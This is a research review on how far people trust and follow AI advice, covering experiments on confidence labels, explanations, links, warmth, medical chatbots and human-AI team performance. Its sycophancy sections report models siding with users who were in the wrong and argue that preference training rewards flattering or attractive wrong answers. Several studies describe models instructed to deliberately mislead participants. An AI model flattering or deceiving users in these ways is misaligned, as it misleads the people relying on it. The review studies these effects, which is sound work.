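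Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is "lost rather than gained". Much of their data fits this. In the second experiment, reliance without feedback was high from the first conversation and showed no systematic change. The third experiment fits less well. Participants whose adviser had a good record gave up a confident right answer 67% of the time with feedback and 38% without it. The researchers did not test that comparison, but a 29-point gap between groups of roughly 50 people is hard to dismiss. Feedback seems to have increased reliance as well as reduced it, and the added reliance did harm when the adviser was wrong.

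### Why people didn't learn without feedback

Earlier experiments with human advisers found that people could sometimes judge an adviser's quality without being told the answers. In one, participants guessed the dates of historical events. In a task like this, people can recognize a poor adviser by an implausible answer, such as 1450 for the American constitution. A choice between two options doesn't provide that clue, and a chatbot can make an unlikely answer sound reasonable.

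Jones and colleagues' participants could tell to some extent from the conversations whether the adviser was right. In the first two experiments combined, the adviser's first conversation, before it had any record, persuaded 84% of the people who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. The figures were 81% and 71% when the researchers pooled all first conversations with the final conversations in which the adviser's record was unrelated to whether it was now arguing for the truth.

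Nearly all of this advantage came from people who were already confident. The estimated advantage of a true argument was about 1 point for someone 50% sure of their first answer and about 17 points for someone 90% sure, mainly because people who were right were harder to mislead when they were confident. This protects people in few of the cases where they would want help. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

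People who resisted false arguments did not go on to distrust the adviser that made them. Without feedback, they were just as ready to follow it in the fifth conversation. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

People who did reach that conclusion often still followed the adviser. In the first experiment, participants who received feedback rated the adviser that was always wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability on average, yet 61% of them adopted its last answer. They relied on it without much trust, as in the case of Ben's quiz answer, and being unsure of one's own answer seems to have the same effect as a deadline. Participants also could not tell why the adviser was wrong. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed it to mislead them.

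### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, some of the advisers were other participants, recruited online, who had to argue for assigned answers just as the model did. The model was now GPT-5, everyone received feedback, and nobody was told whether their adviser was human. Participants ended up with the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with the model and 65% of conversations with a person. Those figures include conversations in which the two sides agreed from the start. Among first conversations that began in disagreement, the gap was wider, at 83% against 50%.

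A good record also helped models more than it helped human advisers. By the last conversation, models that had always been right won 90% of disagreements, compared with 55% for models that had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

One likely reason is that the human advisers often didn't know why their assigned answer was correct. When arguing for the truth, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. One said, for example, that helium "makes it defy gravity". Their messages were also about a quarter as long as the model's. The experiment compares a chatbot with strangers who had no special knowledge and had to defend answers they might not believe. A teacher or doctor would presumably have done better.

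### Wrong answers to trick questions

Unlike Jones and colleagues, who required participants to talk to the adviser, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people decide whether to ask in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people, used seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and a little thought corrects it. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

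An assistant based on GPT-4o appeared next to each question. Hidden instructions, assigned at random, made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had the assistant and 121 did not.

People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. The claim that people follow a wrong AI four times out of five comes from the second figure, which excludes questions where they didn't open the chat. Across all the questions on which the assistant would have given a wrong answer, people followed it about 42% of the time.

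People without the assistant got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% right when it was faulty. Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves. That is one possible explanation, but the experiment recorded only people's answers, not how they reached them. The assistant's wrong answers were also the ones people tend to give unaided. Out of 100 questions on which someone opened the chat and the assistant was wrong, about 80 ended with its wrong answer, but people working alone would have got about 54 of the 100 wrong anyway. If those who opened the chat were about as able as everyone else, the bad advice caused perhaps a third of the 80 errors.

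People with the assistant scored about 51% when averaged over right and wrong advice, about 5 points higher than people without it. Although the assistant was right only half the time, it helped slightly overall because people followed it a little more when it was right.

People's confidence rose more than their accuracy when they used the assistant. Confidence averaged 77.0% with the assistant and 65.3% without it, and it did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more faulty answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they were rewarded for accuracy.

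### Time pressure, money and feedback

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave half of the 485 participants 30 seconds per question. Accuracy on questions without the assistant was 32.6% with the time limit and 46.9% without it. The limit hardly changed how often people followed wrong advice (72.3% against 74.6%), but it lowered how often they followed right advice, from 80.3% to 67.4%. Some participants may have run out of time before entering the answer. The change in how well people separated right from wrong advice was not statistically significant.

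For frequent users of the assistant, good advice more than made up for having less time. Under time pressure, they got 71.3% right when the assistant was accurate but only 12.1% when it was faulty.

In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had got it right.

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
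|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice, when they asked | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice, when they asked | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Accuracy when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People rejected more than twice as much wrong advice while following slightly more of the right advice, so they became better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. They still followed most of the wrong answers. Monetary rewards and feedback also raised accuracy by about 22 points when people had no assistant (last row). Much of the improvement may therefore have come from people trying harder at the questions, with better judgement of the assistant as a side effect. Shaw and Nave always combined the rewards with the feedback, so their separate effects can't be determined from this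 experiment.

The studies also differed in what people could learn from feedback. Jones and colleagues' advisers had a consistent record over the first four conversations, at least in the two extreme groups, so people could learn whom to believe. Shaw and Nave's assistant was right or wrong at random, so people could learn at most that they needed to check every answer.

### Why the two sets of results differ

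People followed wrong advice about 80% of the time in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, but 38% to 48% of the time when Jones and colleagues' participants were confidently right and had no feedback. The two groups started from different positions. Jones and colleagues asked for an answer first, then picked the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence. Shaw and Nave recorded no first answer and counted only the times people chose to ask the assistant, presumably including many when they were stuck.

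When Jones and colleagues instead picked the questions people were least sure of, their rates without feedback were about 90%, higher than Shaw and Nave's. So the participants' own knowledge probably explains more of the difference than the assistants do. The advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiments also argued over several messages, while Shaw and Nave's assistant gave a short explanation. In the third Jones experiment, a conversation persuaded 42% of people, compared with 17% for a bare statement of the answer.

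Shaw and Nave found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to mislead, as did Jones and colleagues. In Shaw and Nave's studies, people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Jones and colleagues' participants were no harder to mislead if they rated their expertise in physics, logic or probability more highly, though few rated themselves as advanced.

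### Doctors with training in AI

Students answering puzzles for course credit have little at stake, and few of them have learned how language models fail. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual medical references. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

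Assessors who did not know which group a doctor was in graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases may have been about twice as large. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

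The training evidently didn't fully protect the doctors from flawed advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant had taken it. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether doctors given the flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce such errors among 72 doctors.

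An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, suggests that clinical experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. The early run of correct suggestions may have had the same effect as the confirmed good record in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

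### Expectations that carry over to other tasks

In the studies described so far, each person used the assistant for one kind of task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The assistant's accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. Participants reported how accurate they thought it was and decided 30 times whether to accept its output or act on their own.

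Their beliefs about the assistant's accuracy on one task partly carried over to the next. If one person finished the grammar task believing that the assistant was 90% accurate and another finished it believing 60%, the first would expect it to be about 9 to 12 percentage points more accurate at travel planning, before seeing any itineraries. This is the lack of specificity that Lee and See described. Biswas and colleagues treat it as a departure from rational behaviour, but some carry-over seems reasonable, because someone who knows nothing about an assistant's travel advice has learned at least a little about it from its grammar. How much carry-over is justified depends on how strongly the assistant's abilities are correlated, which users can't easily find out.

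Within a task, people were too slow to change their estimates of how often an assistant was right. Biswas and colleagues compared these changes with those given by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to combine an earlier belief with new evidence. Suppose someone expects an assistant to be right 70% of the time and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen 7 right answers and 3 wrong ones. If they then see it get 4 out of 10 right, the combined record is 11 out of 20, so their estimate should fall 15 points to 55%. The participants changed their estimates by about half as much as the rule required, which in this example would leave them at about 62%.

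Those beliefs were the main influence on whether people accepted the assistant's output. An undeserved good impression from one task can therefore lead people to rely too much on the assistant in the next, and that impression may fade slowly even when the evidence against it is clear. A bad impression can similarly lead people to rely on the assistant too little.

### Are planted errors a fair test?

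Nearly all of these experimenters created the errors themselves. Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong half the time, and so was the advice given to one group of Qazi's doctors. Some of Jones and colleagues' advisers were never right. The models would have answered many of the questions correctly if left alone. Following a real assistant that is rarely wrong may be sensible, as it was in Fok and Weld's case. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

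If an assistant answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and its user would get 46 right alone, the user can get 95 right by following every answer. A user who corrects three of the assistant's five errors but also rejects three of its right answers still gets 95. Participants in these experiments may have known that chatbots usually answer such questions correctly, and without feedback they had little reason to think this one was different.

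This argument is strongest when checking is difficult or slow. Checking the answer to the bat-and-ball problem takes a few seconds: if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20, not $1.10. Few people could defend skipping that check if the answer mattered. The argument also justifies following the assistant as a general policy, but that policy does not reduce the harm from the five wrong answers.

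Planted errors probably distort the results in two directions. They exaggerate how many errors people meet, so multiplying an 80% follow rate by 50% wrong answers does not measure the everyday harm of chatbots. But frequent errors give people more reason to be on guard. When participants in Jones and colleagues' study received feedback, they were about three times as likely to accept a wrong answer from an adviser with a perfect record as from one that had always been wrong. People may therefore be more likely to accept a rare error from a reliable assistant than an error in the laboratory.

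Experiments with models' own mistakes would avoid the problem, and the results so far are mixed. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions together with AI systems that seem to have made their own errors. The teams missed 3.9% of the chances to benefit from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had first been right. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to use correct help 64.5% of the time. Agreement may be particularly misleading because it gives people no reason to look further.

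*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found much more over-reliance. The researchers gave people 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of them. Seeing the model's top two answers made people considerably more accurate when it was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. These errors were natural, but the questions were not typical of everyday use because they were the hardest ones for the model.

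Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their own notes. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, and the two groups did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. Wholesale copying would probably have produced a detectable difference. But the comparison can't show whether the doctors would have caught a serious error, because their notes could have been similar whether they checked the chatbot's assessment carefully or paid it little attention.

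## What in an answer makes people believe it?

People tend to believe an answer more when it sounds confident, is long, gives reasons or links, or agrees with them. These cues matter most to someone who can't check the answer and doesn't know how reliable the assistant has been. A cue helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it differs between the two and people respond to the difference. Stated confidence can help when it is accurate, and links to sources helped somewhat in one experiment. Length and agreement with the user mostly make people more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it is right.

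### Stated confidence

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer with a label rating its confidence as high, moderate or slight, and could revise their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The label matched the advice on eight puzzles (high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one) and was mismatched on seven. On the remaining five, the label showed moderate confidence.

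Seeing the advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label fitted (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points when it didn't (0 to 4). The table shows how they treated advice that contradicted their first answer. Each figure compares the odds of a bad outcome with those of a good one, so 1 means the two were equally common and lower is better.

| Label on the advice | Keeping a wrong answer against right advice | Giving up a right answer for wrong advice |
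|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Medium confidence | 1.44 | 0.07 |
| Low confidence | 5.96 | 0.14 |

High-confidence labels made people more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. Only eight of the 15 high or low labels matched whether the advice was correct, hardly better than chance, but people used them anyway. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed the mismatches, because they rated advice with a fitting label as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). High confidence had a much larger effect on those ratings (2.48 against 1.87 for low). Everyone also saw the same advice on the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference between 20 and 2 points may come from the puzzles.

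The bottom row is a good argument for letting an assistant sound sure when it has reason to be. Participants mostly rejected right advice that was labeled low-confidence, so an assistant that hedged everything would presumably lose much of its value. Fregosi and colleagues cite an experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI appear more confident than it was sometimes improved people's accuracy. This could work where people give good advice too little weight, but it would also make the AI's errors harder to resist.

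### What the model knows and what the reader can tell

An accurate label requires a system that can estimate when it is likely to be wrong, which language models can do to some degree. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to its own answer, which users normally don't see. They then showed people the answer with the model's usual explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

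They scored both sets of estimates in two ways. For calibration error, they sorted the answers into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |average confidenceₘ − share rightₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. If people are 90% confident about a group of answers and 60% of those answers are right, that group has a gap of 30 points. The second score, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A person can do well on one score and poorly on the other. The user in the first section who expected 75% accuracy on both translations and legal citations would have no calibration error overall but an AUC of only 0.5.

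The three models had AUCs of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78, while the people reading their explanations had AUCs of 0.59, 0.60 and 0.59, not far above chance. The people were also less well calibrated, and on the multiple-choice questions they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. So the models had useful information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. Newer models may write differently, and most everyday questions are probably easier for them.

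### Hedged wording

Assistants can express doubt in words, and small changes in wording can have large effects on reliance. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a reliance rate of 4% for answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's".

In 2024, Kim, Liao and colleagues tested how people respond when an AI search tool hedges its answers to medical questions. When the tool expressed doubt in the first person, participants trusted it less and agreed less with its answers (*Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). Participants could also search the web, which reduced blind agreement. But they were still less accurate overall than people who had no AI, according to *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026).

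Lower agreement is an improvement only if people agree less mainly with wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of the same answer that expressed high, medium or low confidence, and showed them to new participants. They then simulated an assistant whose wording matched its real confidence by keeping only the ratings of explanations where the wording happened to match. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

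However, participants' own answers did not become more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. People who don't know enough to find a better answer gain little from learning that the model's answer is doubtful, unless they can look it up or ask someone.

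### Length and fluency

The same experiment varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the degree of certainty, in about nine words. People were more confident in the model's answer after a long explanation than after a short one, and least confident when they saw no reasons. But the longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the statistical evidence favoured no difference between the two.

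Fluency is harder to separate from content, but two studies reviewed in *The Decision to Verify* suggest that a conversational style has a similar effect. In one, people who mainly used a chatbot were confident even when their accuracy was low, and several explained that its answers "sounded reasonable". In the other, people found information more credible, and were worse at spotting inaccuracies in it, when it came in a conversation rather than in static text such as a Wikipedia article.

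### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A long answer usually also contains reasons, and sometimes links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested these separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Their 308 participants each answered eight questions with two options, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from an AI assistant that was right on half of them. The assistant's answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both an explanation and links. The explanations gave details supporting the answer, but did not necessarily describe how the model reached it.

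The first two columns of figures below show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two, calculated from the first two, show how many questions people would get right if Theta were right 50% or 90% of the time.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People right, Theta 50% accurate | People right, Theta 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
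| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People agreed with the bare answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right, probably because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the wrong answers looked plausible.

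Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong ones by about 5, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. Explanations also reduced the share of people who would have asked a follow-up question, from 71% to 28% when the assistant, Theta, was right and by almost as much when it was wrong.

Links did better, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who ignored the links and about 20% when answers had no links. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so.

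The links had some influence whether or not people read them. Several participants wrote that having sources made an answer more credible. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. The links were genuine and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues warn that poor or broken ones might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy than it is.

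The best format also depends on how accurate the assistant is. Links alone work best when Theta is right half the time, because they help people catch the most errors. Once Theta is right more than about 57% of the time, people would get more questions right with both links and an explanation, because they would accept more of its right answers. This assumes that people would treat a more accurate assistant the same way, which the experiment didn't test.

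Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent, and still agreed with 69.7% of those whose explanations contradicted themselves, although the whole text was under 180 words. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so noticing a contradiction was a reliable way to catch an error. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

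### Warmth and personal tailoring

Other cues concern the relationship between assistant and user more than the quality of the answer. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan and colleagues measured people's trust separately from their decisions. They told 407 people about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. After the conversation, participants decided again and gave a new rating.

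In one experiment, an AI assistant used the same arguments with every participant. With one group it was warm, adding greetings, praise and emojis. With a second group it tailored its explanations, using analogies from each person's work, studies or hobbies. A third group got both and a fourth got neither.

Neither cue significantly changed how much people trusted the assistant. Either cue alone made it less persuasive, lowering confidence in the experts by about 7 points less than the plain assistant did. With both cues, it was about as persuasive as the plain one. One possible reason is that tailoring made the answers about 21 words longer with material unrelated to the budget.

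The two cues changed how much people believed the experts but did not detectably change what they decided. In every group, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. A shift in belief of a few points may be too small to reverse many yes-or-no decisions. People who reported knowing more about AI had less trust in the assistant's competence but were more likely to follow it.

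The budget had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether warmth or tailoring affects people's ability to tell good advice from bad. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 participants answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was right on three, and they could search the web. The warm version of the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and emotional words to the same information. When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with the warm version more than with the neutral one. The researchers think warmth matters most when people are unsure, which might explain why it had no visible effect on the flood budget, where a bad decision had no consequences for participants.

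Warmth is easier to justify when people rely on an assistant too little. Ben, who distrusted chatbots in the first section, might have taken "Joni Mitchell" more seriously from a friendlier assistant. Yazan and colleagues cite a related study of charity appeals, in which people who found a persuasive chatbot warmer also tended to donate more. But a friendly tone would have made "Johnny Cash" more believable by just as much, so whether warmth does good depends on how often the advice is right and whether the user was too sceptical to begin with.

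### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy changes the content of an answer as well as its tone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied it in conflicts between people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's community had judged all the writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

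An assistant that agrees this readily gives its users little information. Suppose half of the people who ask are in the wrong, and the assistant supports everyone who is in the right and 51% of those who aren't. Out of 100 people, it would support about 76, including about 26 who were in the wrong. A person told "you did nothing wrong" would still have a 34% chance of being in the wrong, down from 50% before asking.

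Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

| Change when the AI took the user's side (seven-point scales) | First imagined conflict | Second imagined conflict | Real conflict |
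|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. After a supportive reply, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% after a critical one. But participants rated the supportive replies as better and were more willing to use the AI again. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the AI's ability and integrity 6% to 9% more.

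The experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chats, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, according to the study's 2025 preprint. The results therefore show the difference between support and criticism, and some of that difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The critical chatbot may also have been wrong about a real conflict, since nobody had judged who was at fault.

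In one of these experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although the replies were identical. People who believed that a person had written it trusted the writer more, by about 0.6 points for ability and 1.1 for integrity on scales that run to 7. The label had no significant effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. These are judgements and intentions, which may differ from what people would do in a real dispute. Still, telling users that advice comes from an AI may make them think less of the adviser without making them harder to persuade.

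### Training on what people like

Companies train assistants partly on people's preferences. Usually, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the assistant learns to produce answers that this model scores highly. This rewards accuracy only as far as the raters can recognise it. Suppose raters compare a plain correct answer with an attractive wrong one. If they spot the error 30% of the time and otherwise choose the attractive answer, 70% of their choices will reward the mistake.

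In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants rated how well each answer was justified on a scale from 1 to 7. Answers with explanations scored almost the same whether they were wrong (5.51) or right (5.52), while right answers without explanations scored 2.58. A model trained on these scores would learn to give explanations but would learn almost nothing about being right. When answers had both explanations and links, the right ones scored 5.99 and the wrong ones 5.44, so ratings may better distinguish right answers from wrong ones when people have something to check.

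Cheng and colleagues make a similar argument about sycophancy. Their participants preferred the AI that took their side, so training for user satisfaction could make models more agreeable, and a company that wants people to return has little reason to prevent this. Their experiments are direct evidence of the preference but did not involve training a model on it, so the effect on models is an inference.

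Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models to sound warmer and found that this can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy, according to Yazan and colleagues. The experiments on warmth described above would miss this effect because they changed only how the same information or arguments were presented. A company that trains its assistant to be friendlier may change what the assistant tells people as well as how it sounds.

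## Why do people using an assistant often do worse than the assistant alone?

People who use an assistant usually do better than people working without one, but worse than the assistant does when researchers give it the complete task. This is partly because users leave out facts the assistant needs, and partly because they reject or overlook its correct answers.

### The condition for complementarity

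Whether a person and an AI can achieve complementarity, and do better together than either does alone, depends on the questions that only one of them would get right. In the first section's worked example, only the AI was right on 32 questions and only the person on 12. Compared with copying the AI every time, the person gains a point for each of the 12 they keep and loses a point for each of the 32 they refuse. The pair therefore beats the AI only if

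share of wrong AI answers rejected / share of right AI answers rejected > a / h

Here a is the number of questions only the AI gets right and h is the number only the person gets right. Both shares count only those questions. In the example a / h is 32/12, so to do better than the AI alone, the person has to reject wrong answers at more than about 2.7 times the rate at which they reject right ones. They rejected both at the same rate, 25%.

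A large h requires a person who knows or can do something the AI can't. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites work by Hemmer and colleagues that traces complementarity to such differences in information and ability. If the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, h shrinks and the person can add little.

The condition also assumes that the final answer is either the person's first answer or the assistant's. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that the pair may settle on an answer neither had proposed, so they can improve even on questions both first got wrong. This is probably more common with a draft or a treatment plan than with a two-option question.

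### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, corrected for small samples. On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

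The average combines two opposite results. Pairs did better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was the better partner (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same interface and AI accuracy for different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
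|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves. That seems plausible, but another, simpler reason is that the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they reviewed. Someone who is better than the AI can ignore it without doing worse, but someone who is worse than the AI has to defer to it most of the time just to match it.

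The type of task mattered too. Pairs did worse on decisions, where people chose from fixed options (g = −0.27), and seemed to do better on creative tasks (g = 0.19). The gain could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that an AI can take over, while in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

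Most of those experiments predate chatbots, but a larger review found the same pattern with generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for experiments, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This suggests that newer systems are not closing the gap, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses disappeared when the earlier review counted only studies from 2022 and 2023.

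The second of those figures comes from only 171 results, because few experimenters had measured the AI by itself. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so they may have missed mistakes by the agents. Still, the two reviews found the same pattern despite sharing almost no studies.

### A trial with the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a trial of chatbots as a source of medical advice and was published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

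The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the models received the full scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and did significantly better at naming conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times higher, which implies that it did so in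 a little under half of cases.

The 94.9% figure may overstate how well the models did. An answer counted as right if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a model that lists many conditions has more chances of a match than participants, who listed 1.33 on average. The course of action is a fairer comparison because models and participants both had to pick one of five options. The gap there was smaller, about 12 points, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

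### What the conversations lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where the information went missing.

| Share of cases in which the model named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

On average, about 26 points were lost before the model made a useful suggestion, and at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Command R+ scored lowest when given the whole scenario and highest in conversation. The differences in conversation are small enough to be due to chance, but the solo scores would have been a poor guide to choosing a model for the public.

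Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several participants mainly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed what the model discussed.

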